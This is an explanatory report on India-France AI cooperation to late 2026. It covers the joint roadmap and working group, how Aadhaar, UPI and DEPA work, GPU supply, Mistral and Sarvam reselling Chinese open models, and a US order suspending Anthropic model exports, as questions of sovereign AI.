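| Open language models for both countries' languages | Research partnerships to build them | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No, dropped from the texts |
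| Electronic components and computing capacity for AI | Industrial partnerships | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No, dropped from the texts |
| Academic research | Studies of AI's social consequences | Early joint call in AI and applied mathematics | University chair on "AI, Innovation and Culture"; call not mentioned | Partly, but the subject kept changing |
| Centre for digital sciences | Letter of intent | Declaration of intent | "Establishment" listed as an outcome | Yes, but no budget or opening date |
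| AI in health | Digital health named as a priority | Launch of the centre at AIIMS | Centre not mentioned | Yes, in February 2026 |
| Data sharing | Common resources for data and data protection | Partnership on health data | Letter of intent on health data; DEPA named | Yes |
| Startups | Places for ten at Station F | Talks about more | Places for ten more | Yes |
| Child safety online | Link existing projects | Not mentioned | Made a priority, with technical methods named | Yes |

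Most of the items became more specific, usually where an existing institution, such as a hospital, research institute or startup campus, could take charge.

The two aims that disappeared, joint language models and computing hardware, are the closest to what Macron meant by independence. By 2026 the governments affirmed openness as a principle but no longer proposed a joint model. They may have concluded that such projects were too expensive, or better left to companies. The roadmap builds on the 2025 declaration, so the earlier aims formally still stand. Some work also went on outside these texts. For example, Macron announced the tool for translation into Indian languages two days after the leaders' talks in Mumbai. But judging by the official documents, the partnership had moved away from building AI and towards governing it, researching it and sharing data for it.

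Lists of outcomes also make progress look faster than it is. One of the 13 results from Nice is "expanded possibilities for using India's real-time payment system" in France, which repeats the wording of the February 2025 statement. Modi posted from Nice that the two countries "have decided to elevate" their ties to a Special Global Strategic Partnership, though they had already done so in February. The letter of intent on health data came after the two institutions had launched the project it concerned during the Delhi summit.

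### The AI Working Group

The AI Working Group is the only new body the two governments have created specifically for AI policy. Its nearest forerunner was the series of policy roundtables in 2025, which also included companies and academics. A joint working group normally operates between governments, so it should be better placed than the roundtables to agree on common positions.

Official sources describe the group's purpose differently. The list of outcomes has a group "focused on AI governance". In the account of the leaders' talks on PMIndia (2026), Modi and Macron discussed expanding cooperation on AI and agreed to create the group "for the purpose", which could cover almost any joint work on AI. The Indian foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told reporters in Nice that it would focus on "artificial intelligence and its global governance", according to the Tribune's *India-France adopt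 Innovation Roadmap 2030, unveil 13 outcomes* (2026). The Indian embassy in Paris used almost the same words in its July brief. Press reports described a broader role, and StratNews Global added research and capacity building.

These are different jobs. A group on AI governance might compare the two countries' laws and bring their regulators together, as the roadmap suggests. A group on global governance would mainly involve diplomats, who could prepare joint positions for the United Nations, the G7 or the next AI summit. A group meant to expand cooperation in general would need research ministries and funding agencies to pay for the projects.

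Misri's version is probably the best guide. The embassy still used it in a text written some weeks after the event, and it suits a relationship that diplomats have largely run. It also covers both domestic and international questions, perhaps deliberately. The governments have not published terms of reference that would settle the matter.

The two governments also have not named any members or chairs, or said which ministries will lead. The Week reported in June that the group "has also been established", but the official wording is only that the leaders "agreed to create" it. By early December 2026, almost six months later, there was no public report of a meeting.

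That delay is not unusual. The two countries signed a declaration of intent on health in January 2024, and their joint working group on health first met a year later. Some of these groups do go on to meet regularly, such as the one on counterterrorism, which held its 17th meeting in September 2025. So far the AI group has only been announced, but it is too early to call it a failure.

### The November dialogue in Paris

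Another body agreed in Nice started meeting sooner. The June list called it the Economic Security Dialogue, but it first met, in Paris on 10 November 2026, as the Economic Security and Critical Technologies Dialogue. IANS's *India and France deepen cooperation in space, critical technologies and economic security* (2026) reports that Misri and Martin Briens, the secretary general of the French foreign ministry, co-chaired it. They held the delayed space dialogue on the same day.

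The longer name could suggest a bigger role for AI. In June, StratNews Global had listed the planned subjects as critical minerals, semiconductors, cybersecurity, critical technologies and supply chains. AI depends heavily on semiconductors, so this would be a sensible place to take up the cooperation on components that had dropped out of the AI texts.

The official account of the meeting doesn't show that this happened. The Indian Awaaz's *India and France Strengthen Cooperation in Critical Technologies, cyber security* (2026) lists the subjects as supply chains, critical technologies, cybersecurity and industrial partnerships. It doesn't mention AI or semiconductors. The Indian embassy's announcement emphasized supply chains.

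AI may still have come up under "critical technologies", since the February joint statement had included it in that category, along with space, nuclear energy and cyber. But when the same two officials met in April for regular consultations between the foreign ministries, the official statement listed AI among the subjects discussed, according to The Tribune. Its absence in November suggests that it was not a main item, though a short press summary isn't proof.

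The two sides noted that the dialogue "complemented" the Innovation Roadmap 2030. They also agreed to work on the priorities they had identified, which the Indian ministry's summary does not specify.

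## How does India's digital public infrastructure work, and can AI be built on it?

The parts of India Stack do different jobs and have different operators. Macron's example of a street vendor shows how they fit together.

### Opening an account with Aadhaar

Suppose the vendor wants a bank account but has no identity number. At an enrolment centre, an operator records the vendor's name, date of birth, gender and address, takes a photograph, and scans ten fingerprints and both irises. Most people bring documents, but an officially approved "introducer" can vouch for someone who has none. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), the government body that runs Aadhaar, then compares the vendor's biometric data with the data already on file. If there is no match, it issues a random 12-digit number. The number identifies a resident but doesn't prove citizenship.

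Authentication is simpler because it compares one person with one record. At the bank, the vendor gives the Aadhaar number and puts a finger on a scanner. The device encrypts the print and sends it through a licensed intermediary to UIDAI, which replies yes or no. An iris scan, a face scan or a one-time code on the vendor's phone can replace the fingerprint. If the vendor agrees, UIDAI also sends the bank the vendor's name, address and photograph, and the bank can open the account.

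Macron's account is a little too simple. He said that the vendor had "no papers" ten years earlier, but Aadhaar mostly gave a new number to people who already had some. By 2015, only about 219,000 of 835 million holders had enrolled through an introducer, the route for people without documents, according to UIDAI's reply to a freedom of information request. A bank account was also within reach in February 2016, since UIDAI had issued almost a billion numbers by then and the government had been promoting accounts with no minimum balance since 2014. The vendor did lack a cheap way to take payments by phone, because UPI only started that April.

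### Taking a payment with UPI

A customer now buys a snack for 50 rupees.

1. The customer opens a payment app and scans the vendor's QR code. The code contains a UPI ID, an address that stands in for a bank account number.
2. The customer enters the amount and a secret PIN. The app passes the instruction to its sponsoring bank, which forwards it to the central switch. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), a non-profit company that banks own, runs the switch.
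3. NPCI finds the account behind the vendor's UPI ID and sends a debit request to the customer's bank. That bank checks the PIN and the balance and takes out the money.
4. NPCI sends a credit request to the vendor's bank, which adds the money to the vendor's account. Both sides get a confirmation within seconds.

The banks settle what they owe one another later. The apps don't hold the money, and customer and vendor can use different ones.

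### Sharing data with consent

The health ID works like an index to medical records, which stay on each hospital's own system. If the vendor falls ill, they can scan a code at the hospital to share their personal details with the registration desk. The hospital can then link a test result to the vendor's ID. When another doctor asks to see the result, the vendor approves the request on their phone and the first hospital releases it.

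DEPA applies the same idea more widely, and it has gone furthest in finance. If the vendor wants a loan, the lender sends a request through an account aggregator, a licensed company that manages consent. The request must specify which data the lender wants, for what purpose and for how long. If the vendor approves, the bank sends its statements in encrypted form through the aggregator, which cannot read them. Six months of UPI receipts may convince a lender that the business is real, which helps a vendor who has no property to offer as security. The vendor can withdraw consent later, but the lender will already have seen the data. It is also hard for people who badly need a loan to refuse consent.

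In the Innovation Roadmap 2030, published on PMIndia, the two governments have research, healthcare and public services in mind. Sharing data for these uses is harder than sharing it for a loan. A vendor seeking a loan knows what the lender wants and gets something in return, while a patient may have no clear idea what researchers will do with a medical record.

### Macron's three figures

Macron's usage figures for India Stack are not transcription errors, because NDTV (2026) reported the same ones.

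The identity figure of 1.4 billion is slightly high. UIDAI put the number of living Aadhaar holders at about 1.34 billion in early 2026, after cancelling the numbers of more than 20 million people who had died. The count of holders also doesn't measure how much they use the system. UIDAI's chairman, Neelkanth Mishra, said in September that it handled about 100 million authentications a day and was preparing for 250 to 300 million, according to Prokerala's *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure for 300 million daily authentications* (2026). One person may account for several of a day's authentications.

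The figure of 20 billion payments a month was, if anything, too low. India's central bank counted 133 billion UPI transactions in the first half of 2026, or about 22 billion a month, according to Prokerala's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes* (2026). IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026) reports 24.72 billion in November, 21 percent more than a year earlier. Most UPI payments are small. In the first half of the year they averaged 1,297 rupees and made up 86.7 percent of India's non-cash payments by number but only 9.6 percent by value.

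But this figure counts payments, not people. Sameer Nigam, the head of PhonePe, the largest UPI app, said in October that about 450 million people used UPI and 600 million more had yet to join. He was arguing that newcomers had plenty of room to grow, so 600 million may be too high. Even so, fewer than a third of Indians seem to use the system. Macron said India had proved wrong those who thought that 1.4 billion people "could not be brought into the digital economy", but India still has some way to go before that is true of payments.

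Macron's figure of 500 million health IDs was far too low. By July there were more than 930 million, according to IANS's *Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission links over 104 crore health records* (2026). Unless the total nearly doubled in five months, he was using an old figure. But the number of IDs overstates how widely they are used. Hospitals and other providers had linked 1.04 billion records to them, an average of little more than one each. Regular patients probably have several records, so a great many IDs must have none.

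Daily use is smaller still, with nearly 400,000 patients a day scanning a code to register for outpatient visits at 30,800 health facilities, according to ANI's *India Hits 25 Cr OPD Registrations via ABHA Scan Service* (2026). The service had handled 250 million registrations by August, including more than 5 million at AIIMS in New Delhi, the hospital that hosts the joint AI centre. Scanning spares patients in crowded hospitals some queueing and paperwork, but the registration figures don't show that doctors read or use records from elsewhere.

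### Who pays for free payments?

The vendor pays nothing, but running UPI costs around 200 billion rupees a year, according to industry estimates in Mondal's *The art and science behind UPI transaction fee* (2026). At the volumes of early 2026, that is about three-quarters of a rupee per payment. Banks and payment companies bear most of this cost and can hope to recover some of it by selling loans and insurance to the customers they gain. A parliamentary committee found that the government's subsidy covered only about 11 percent of operating costs, and warned that the shortage of income could limit spending on security and on expansion into smaller towns.

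In September the government decided to start charging some shops for UPI payments, which had been free for merchants since January 2020. From 15 October, these shops would pay 0.4 percent on payments above 2,000 rupees, capped at 300 rupees, so a 3,000-rupee payment would cost the shop 12 rupees. Mondal's *Centre sets 0.4% fee on UPI merchant payments above Rs 2,000* (2026) reports that small vendors who receive up to 100,000 rupees a month through UPI codes would remain exempt, so Macron's vendor would probably still pay nothing. Customers would not pay either. The finance ministry had promised in August that UPI would "remain free for citizens", according to ANI's *UPI MDR* (2026).

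Under the plan, the customer's bank would get 40 percent of the income, payment gateways 30 percent, the app 20 percent and the app's sponsoring bank 10 percent, according to The Pioneer's *No MDR hike on UPI fee from October 15* (2026). The opposition called the fee a tax, and traders lobbied the finance minister against it. Two days before the start date, NPCI postponed the fee until after the Diwali festival in early November. It was still not in force on 30 November.

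This matters for any country that wants to copy UPI. India kept UPI free by leaving banks and payment companies to cover most of the cost, and after more than six years it finds it politically difficult to charge even larger shops.

### What an AI service can use

India Stack can handle some tedious and expensive work for AI developers. Aadhaar can confirm who a user is, UPI can collect or pay out very small sums, and DEPA can supply personal data that the user has agreed to share. Developers can reach users through the phones and payment apps that hundreds of millions of people already use.

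Kisan e-Mitra, a government chatbot, answers farmers' questions about PM-KISAN, which pays them 6,000 rupees a year into bank accounts linked to Aadhaar. The infrastructure can help here because the payment and the recipient are both on record, so there is something definite to look up when a farmer asks why the money hasn't arrived. In 2025 the government counted more than 20,000 questions a day, in 11 languages. That is very small beside the 200 million farmers Macron mentioned, and the count doesn't show how many of the answers were right.

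There is better evidence for weather forecasts. In 2025 the agriculture ministry texted AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers. In an earlier field experiment in the state of Telangana, by the economist Fiona Burlig and colleagues, farmers whose forecast was worse than they expected planted less land, and those whose forecast was better than they expected spent more on their crops. The experiment used a different forecast, so it supports the general idea of sending farmers forecasts more than it supports the 2025 programme. Sending text messages also requires only a list of phone numbers, so this is weak evidence that AI services depend on India Stack.

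The stack provides no chips or models and little training data. DEPA was designed to send one person's records to one recipient for a stated purpose, but a language model needs enormous amounts of text from many people. DEPA's designers have proposed a version for AI training that would let developers work on pooled data inside a secure computing environment without removing it. Even that version would suit medical or financial models better than a Marathi language model.

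Developers can build AI services on India's systems, but the AI doesn't have to be Indian. In October 2025, the Indian payment company Razorpay, NPCI and the American company OpenAI announced a test of shopping through ChatGPT with payment by UPI. UIDAI is also preparing for AI agents that would prove a person's identity for them, according to Kanchwala's *'Instead Of Humans Trying To Authenticate, They May Delegate It To Agents'* (2026). Indians will presumably want to use whichever agents work best, including foreign ones.

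### Exclusion, privacy and leaks

The most serious objection to Aadhaar is that it can cut poor people off from help they are entitled to. Manual work and age wear down fingerprints, and a scanner in a village shop may have no connection. In the state of Jharkhand, the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar ran a large experiment on biometric checks for subsidised food. The checks alone did not reduce theft, and households that had not previously linked an Aadhaar number received about 10 percent less in benefits on average. When the state later used the transaction data to decide how much grain to send to each shop, theft fell sharply, but so did the amount that legitimate households received.

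Supporters reply that Aadhaar works for nearly everyone and that officials must accept other proof of identity when it fails. In a large 2019 survey by the consultancy Dalberg, more than 90 percent of users said they were satisfied. Mishra argues that Aadhaar allows "trust to be established at a distance and at a very low cost". Both sides can be right, because a problem that affects 1 percent of Aadhaar's 1.34 billion holders affects more than 13 million people. The Jharkhand results suggest that they are often the people with the most to lose.

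Privacy campaigners worry that if banks, phone companies, tax offices and welfare agencies all hold a person's Aadhaar number, their records will be much easier to combine into a profile of that person. UIDAI replies that it doesn't learn why someone is authenticating or store what they do next.

The Indian Supreme Court ruled on these questions on 26 September 2018. It upheld Aadhaar by four votes to one and allowed the government to require it for welfare benefits and income tax. But companies could no longer rely on the Aadhaar law to demand authentication, and banks and phone companies could not make the number compulsory. Schools could not require it for admission, and UIDAI could keep authentication records for only six months instead of five years. The dissenting judge, D. Y. Chandrachud, considered the whole law unconstitutional, partly because the government had passed it as a money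 bill, which limited the power of the upper house.

Parliament loosened some of those limits in 2019, letting banks and phone companies use Aadhaar again if the customer volunteers. In January 2025 the government opened authentication to a wider range of private services, and more than 600 organisations now use it. The requirement that customers volunteer protects them only if they can refuse, and a street vendor with no other documents probably can't.

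Leaks are the best-documented problem. In January 2018 a newspaper reporter paid 500 rupees for a login that gave access to names, addresses and other details of Aadhaar holders. In October 2023 the security firm Resecurity found someone offering the personal data of 815 million Indians for sale, including Aadhaar numbers. Indian press reports traced this data to the Indian Council of Medical Research, now the Indian partner in the health data pilot with France. UIDAI usually answers that nobody has broken into its central store of biometric data, and neither case shows otherwise. But names, addresses and Aadhaar numbers are enough for fraud, and many organisations hold copies outside the central database, which is where these leaks occurred.

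### An Indian switch and foreign apps

Macron called India Stack "sovereign". The word fairly describes UPI's central switch, but less so the apps people use to reach it. PhonePe, which the American retailer Walmart controls, handled 45.1 percent of UPI transactions in October 2026, and Google Pay handled 31.9 percent, according to Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline* (2026). Their combined share of 77 percent was down from 85.1 percent two years earlier.

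NPCI announced a limit of 30 percent per app in November 2020. An app that reached the limit would have to stop taking new users, but its existing users could keep making payments. NPCI has extended the deadline for the big apps twice, most recently to 31 December 2026. People familiar with the matter told Business Standard that NPCI would probably extend it again. They linked the delay to the postponed merchant fee, which was supposed to give smaller apps the money to compete.

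Rahul Chari, a co-founder of PhonePe, says the danger of relying on a few apps is "a solved engineering problem", because users can easily switch between them. This is reasonable, since the money stays in Indian banks and a PhonePe user can connect the same account to a rival app. But the ability to switch is less reassuring if an app that handles nearly half of all payments fails at a busy time, because its rivals would have to absorb the traffic at once.

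The foreign owners also gain a valuable position on a network that Indian banks mostly pay for. Business Today's *UPI MDR* (2026) reported that Randeep Surjewala, a politician from the opposition Congress party, argued that the government should have charged them $50 million to $100 million a year instead of introducing a merchant fee. This is an uncomfortable precedent for AI, because American companies won most of the customers on an open network that India built and governs.

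### What has France adopted?

France has so far copied very little of India's system. The Eiffel Tower became the first French merchant to accept UPI in February 2024, through the French payment company Lyra, and the department store Galeries Lafayette followed in Paris that July. In their February 2026 joint statement, published on PMIndia, the leaders called France "the first European country to offer UPI" and said that several flagship stores accepted it. In June 2026 The Week reported that UPI would "soon" be available at Paris Charles de Gaulle and Nice airports.

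In France, UPI is for Indian visitors. A tourist scans a code and pays from a rupee account, and the shop receives euros. Someone who has only a French bank account can't use it. The leaders said the aim was to make Paris "a more attractive destination for Indian tourists".

France's FranceConnect service lets people reach public services with a login they already have, for example from the tax office or the health insurance system. The France Identité app puts the national identity card on a phone. Neither gives people a single biometric number to use with banks, phone companies and welfare offices, as Aadhaar does. A French Aadhaar would face a serious legal obstacle. In 2012 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, struck down a plan for a central biometric file covering almost the whole population, because the authorities could have used it for much more than issuing identity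 documents.

In payments, the two are closer. Since October 2025, EU law has required most banks in the euro area to offer instant transfers for no more than they charge for ordinary ones. Wero, a phone payment service that a group of European banks launched in France in 2024, feels much like UPI to a customer. Its backers also want to reduce Europe's dependence on Visa and Mastercard. But Wero is a single brand controlled by the banks, whereas UPI is a shared network on which rival apps compete. The European design makes it harder for Google to take over the banks' relationship with their customers, and probably harder for a good new app to enter the market.

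India and the eurozone are working on a more substantial connection. In November 2025 India's central bank announced that it and the European Central Bank had agreed to start building a link between UPI and TIPS, the eurozone's system for settling instant payments. The link would mainly be used to send money between India and the euro area, so it could help Indians living in France as well as Indian tourists.

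## What does "sovereign AI" mean for India and for France?

"Sovereign AI" can mean that a country builds its own AI, runs foreign models on its own machines, or has enough legal power over a foreign supplier to feel safe. Training a model that competes with the best costs billions of dollars, while running a published one takes little more than a data centre and good engineers. In Delhi, Macron used the word loosely, to cover both Mistral's models and India's payment system.

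Companies that sell sovereign AI define it more precisely, in ways that suit their products. *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, by the French developer Mistral, lists four things a customer should keep: data inside its own boundaries, models it can control and customise, private and predictable computing power, and systems it can audit. The list is sensible for a bank, but a French bank could meet all four conditions with a Chinese model on American chips, so meeting them would not show that France is independent.

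Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam, India's best-known model developer, warned in November that foreign models could turn India into a "digital colony", according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026).

AI depends on a long chain of suppliers, and a country can be independent in one part of it and helpless in another. This is roughly where the two countries stood in late 2026:

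| Layer | India | France | Important outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Buys them, mostly from Nvidia | Buys them, mostly from Nvidia and AMD | American designers, Taiwanese factories |
| Data centres and energy | Indian operators and very large American projects; mostly coal power | Mistral's own sites and larger foreign-funded projects; mostly nuclear power | American cloud companies, Gulf investors |
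| Models | Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and others, with public support | Mistral | The US for the strongest models, China for the strongest open ones |
| Data | Public digital systems; text and speech in many languages | Large health and administrative records | Foreign chatbots that collect users' conversations |
| Applications | Government services and local startups, but ChatGPT is very popular | Mistral's assistant and business tools | American assistants and office software |
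| Law over the supplier | Indian law for Indian companies | French and EU law for French companies | US law, which follows American companies abroad |

### Who makes the chips?

Neither country makes the chips that the leading models run on. About 15 private companies, including Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta, supply the 38,000 GPUs that Macron praised in Delhi. The Indian government doesn't own these GPUs, but it subsidises the rent for startups, researchers and other approved users under the IndiaAI Mission, a public programme with a budget of about 104 billion rupees (a little over $1 billion).

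Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that the first round of bidding brought in 18,693 GPUs, of which 14,376, or 77 percent, were Nvidia's H100 and H200 models. The other manufacturers it names, AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google, are also American. In October the government was planning to add 10,000 GPUs, which would bring the total to about 48,000 if the speech's figure of 38,000 was right.

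The chips are cheap to rent, at an average of about 115 rupees an hour after three rounds of bidding, but the suppliers have struggled to find users. A senior official told the newspaper that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government therefore intends to let the suppliers sell computing time to foreign customers at commercial rates. In the latest round, it will also buy five years of GPU time in advance to guarantee the suppliers an income.

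Government usage figures support the official's complaint. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that the government had approved 9.3 million GPU hours for 237 projects by August. All 38,000 GPUs running around the clock would provide that many hours in about ten days. The figure may exclude chips that the government set aside for the largest models, so actual use could be much higher. Even so, a shortage of GPUs doesn't seem to be the main obstacle for most Indian developers. They may lack data, experienced staff or paying customers.

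France depends on the same suppliers. When Mistral announced its computing business in June 2025, it planned to start with 18,000 of Nvidia's latest chips. Nvidia is also a Mistral shareholder. Briski's *NVIDIA Partners With Mistral AI to Accelerate New Family of Open Models* describes how Nvidia engineers worked with Mistral to make the Mistral 3 models run well on Nvidia hardware. Alice Recoque, the European supercomputer that Macron mentioned in Delhi, will use AMD's chips.

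Europe has one strong source of leverage in ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines every manufacturer of advanced chips needs. American chip designers therefore depend on Europe as well. ASML is also a major investor in Mistral. But France can't use this leverage alone because ASML is in the Netherlands, and India has nothing comparable.

### Data centres and electricity

Mistral has begun to run its own data centres, a change from renting American ones. According to VentureBeat (2026), the company has trained models since early 2026 at a 40-megawatt site in Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. A 10-megawatt site in nearby Les Ulis, for running finished models, was due to open by September, and Mistral plans to develop another site in Borlänge, Sweden, through 2027.

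Mistral wants up to a gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030, and the two French sites together provide 5 percent of that. To finance the rest, it wants European companies to pool long-term commitments to buy computing time, a plan it describes in *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026). In July, Microsoft and Mistral (2026) announced that Microsoft has also agreed to use part of Mistral's European capacity. A large, reliable customer makes it easier to borrow money for construction, but an American company will now use some of the capacity that Mistral is building to make Europe less dependent on American companies.

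India has many domestic data-centre operators, but American companies are behind several of the largest new projects. Google announced in October 2025 that it would spend $15 billion over five years on an AI hub in Visakhapatnam. Two months later, Microsoft promised India $17.5 billion over four years, and Amazon promised $35 billion by 2030 across all its businesses there. During the February summit, OpenAI agreed to become the first customer of the Tata group's new data-centre business, starting with 100 megawatts, twice the capacity of Mistral's two French sites combined.

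### Small Indian models and large European ones?

Macron's contrast between small Indian models and large European ones is wrong about both, though it neatly presented the two countries as partners rather than rivals.

The Indian government is supporting 20 proposals for foundation models, twelve for large models and eight for small ones, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told Parliament in July, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). (ANI called the twelve "language" models in July and "multimodal" models, which also handle images or sound, in August.) The supported models include two from Sarvam, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the larger one needs more than 50 gigabytes of memory, several times what a good phone has.

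Other Indian projects fit Macron's description better. Gnani.ai is developing a model that takes in speech and answers in speech, which could be very useful to people who have difficulty reading. BharatGen, a project led by Indian universities, is building models for several Indian languages. The IndiaAI Mission released two more models in early November (IANS, *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models*, 2026) and a family called Chariot-1 on 26 November (IANS, *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission*, 2026). Small models are thus one of many approaches India is trying.

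Mistral sells models of every size, from compact Mistral 3 models for small devices to Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters but uses only a fraction of them for each piece of text. Sarvam's biggest model is less than a sixth of that size. The largest European models are bigger than the largest Indian ones, but this has more to do with money than with a difference in philosophy.

### Who owns Mistral and Sarvam?

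Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion, well above the €12 billion Macron had quoted in February. The company calls it the largest share sale by a European technology company. South Korea's Samsung led the round. One of the two co-leads was a fund backed by the European Commission (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). The other investors include the French state bank Bpifrance, the government of Luxembourg and many American firms, including Nvidia, BlackRock, Andreessen Horowitz and Salesforce.

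Together, the new investors and the existing ones who put in more money got at most about a seventh of the company. Mistral remains a French company under French law, so foreign shareholders don't necessarily threaten its independence. But they expect a return, and sovereignty has value to them only if customers will pay for it. Mistral says it serves more than 125 large companies worldwide, so the "over a million major clients" in the transcript of Macron's speech looks like a slip or another transcription error.

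Sarvam is much smaller. Investors valued it at $1.5 billion in April. The Indian government was expected to take a 1 to 2 percent stake in return for the computing time it had subsidised, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. The stake would give taxpayers a share of any profits but very little say over the company. Sarvam's main private backers include two American venture capital firms, Khosla Ventures and Lightspeed. Lightspeed has also invested in Mistral.

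### How far behind are they?

In late 2026, the strongest commercially available models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Mistral and Sarvam trail both groups. Macron more or less conceded this the day before his speech, saying that France and India "might be lagging behind the US and China", according to Open Magazine's *India, France share "same objective" on AI innovation* (2026).

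The size of the gap is harder to judge, but Mistral's product range gives a hint. In August the company began hosting outside models, starting with those of the Chinese developer Z.ai. According to TechCentral.ie's *Mistral to host external models, GLM first* (2026), customers can use Mistral's models for general tasks and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 for complex coding and for agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Mistral probably wouldn't offer GLM-5.2 for coding if it had a better coding model of its own.

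Anthropic raised more than $80 billion in its stock market listing in November, more than 20 times Mistral's record funding round. A gap that large makes it risky to rely on Macron's claim that "the smartest AI is not the most expensive".

But a model can be useful without being the best in the world. Sarvam trains its models from scratch in India and focuses its business on Indian languages and local deployment, according to *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). A clinic that needs notes in Kannada may care more about language support, local deployment and price than about a model's skill in advanced mathematics. The danger for Sarvam is that American and Chinese models are also improving in Indian languages, and their developers can spread the cost over many more customers.

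### The champions that sell Chinese models

In the same week that Raghavan warned about a digital colony, Sarvam began selling access to Chinese models. Its new Token Factory offers models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai alongside its own. Business Standard reported in *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026) that many Indians were angry that a company built with public support was offering Chinese models. Sarvam was already processing 450 billion tokens (fragments of words) a day with one DeepSeek model.

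The founders answered that building models is expensive and that selling access to popular ones brings in money to fund it. They also said that because the Chinese models run on machines in India, users' data stays in the country. Otherwise, Raghavan said, Indians would give up their data as well as their money to use AI. He added that private investors had paid for all the chips involved. The Indian government accepted this defence and denied any misuse of its support, according to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026).

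Mistral had done nearly the same thing three months earlier and drawn much less attention. Its technical documentation page *Z.ai GLM 5.2* (2026) states that the company serves the Chinese model without modifications. By the end of the year, the leading AI companies of both countries were selling models from the same Chinese developer as sovereign AI.

Running a downloaded Chinese open-weight model is much safer than sending the same questions to a server in China. Once Sarvam or Mistral has downloaded the model, Beijing can't switch it off, and the developer in China doesn't see what users type. But whoever downloads the model has no say in how it was trained, and Chinese models tend to follow the official line on sensitive subjects, including, for India, its disputed border with China. It is also very hard to check a model for deliberately hidden behaviour. And the developer can stop publishing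 new models at any time, which would leave India and France with a working model that slowly went out of date.

### When another government steps in

Suppliers also have to obey their own governments. American law can require US companies to hand over data they control abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he couldn't guarantee that data stored in France would never reach American authorities without French consent.

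A month later, Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because of a new round of European Union sanctions. It restored them only after Nayara went to court in Delhi. Replacing American suppliers with French ones would therefore leave India subject to EU rules instead of American ones, which may be an improvement but would still mean depending on foreign law.

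The most dramatic case came on 12 June 2026, when the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of its newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and to stop foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using them. The administration said it feared that intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might get hold of the models, and that people might use them for cyberattacks, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). Anthropic shut down both models for all customers to ensure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

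Macron and Modi met in Nice two days later, where Macron warned of a temptation to close AI models and use them as a tool of power. According to the Tribune's fuller account, he said this had happened "in recent days". He did not name the United States or Anthropic, but *'Cooperative AI' on the table as Modi, Macron aim to deepen ties* (Mohan, 2026) connected the remark with the order, which is very likely what Macron meant.

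The order supported Macron's case better than anything in his Delhi speech. A French or Indian hospital that relied on one of those models would have lost it overnight, through no fault of its own and with no one to appeal to. Washington could not have withdrawn an open model already running on the hospital's own computers. This also worries people concerned about misuse, because nobody can recall an open model from criminals either. Macron didn't say how he would deal with that.

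Modi responded differently. On 17 June, at a session on AI that Macron had put on the agenda of the G7 summit in Evian, he said that "democratic nations should have access to such AI models" to protect their critical infrastructure, according to PMIndia. He argued that no country is secure in cyberspace unless all are. So Modi wanted India to be able to use closed American models, while Macron wanted alternatives to them. Both aims are reasonable, and a government can pursue both at once, but only Macron's would reduce dependence on those models.

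The two governments announced no joint plan in case it happened again. In Nice they agreed to create the AI Working Group and a dialogue on economic security, but officials had presumably prepared both before Lutnick sent his letter, and neither has a stated task of securing access to models. The order did not permanently end Anthropic's public releases, since the company brought out a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, in November.

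### Is it dependency or "intelligent convergence"?

Macron presented foreign partnerships as compatible with independence. In Delhi, he praised India's partnership with the United Arab Emirates, which covers a supercomputing cluster, shared data centres and an "innovation corridor". According to Digital Watch, he called such arrangements, including France's own with the Emirates, "intelligent convergence" between governments and companies.

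One test of sovereignty is what would happen if the foreign partner withdrew. For Emirati money in France, Macron's answer holds up fairly well. The Emirati investor MGX is building a giant campus near Paris with Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia. If relations worsened, the buildings and the power connection would still be in France and under French law. MGX might withhold its next instalment, which would hurt, but there are other investors. However, foreign owners will take much of the profit and have a say in who can rent the machines.

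The answer is weaker for the computing hardware inside the buildings. During the summit, the Emirati company G42 announced that it would build a supercomputer in India with Cerebras, an American chipmaker. The Emirates can supply capital, but they themselves need American approval to buy the best American chips. India's partnership with the Gulf spreads the financial risk without reducing the dependence on the American government.

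India has also tied itself more closely to the United States, which makes it difficult to describe its approach as a path between the two great powers. In a trade statement in early February 2026, the two countries promised to increase trade in GPUs and other data-centre equipment. On 20 February, at the same summit where Macron had spoken the day before, India signed the Pax Silica declaration, the basis of an American-led group that aims to secure supply chains for minerals, chips and AI. India needs the chips, and membership may make a sudden cut-off less likely.

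Dependence can go both ways, and India has some influence of its own. American companies want its users and engineers badly enough to promise tens of billions of dollars, and the Indian government could make it harder for them to operate there. This might discourage a company from treating India badly, but it would do less to discourage the US government, which in June was willing to impose heavy burdens on one of its own leading AI companies.

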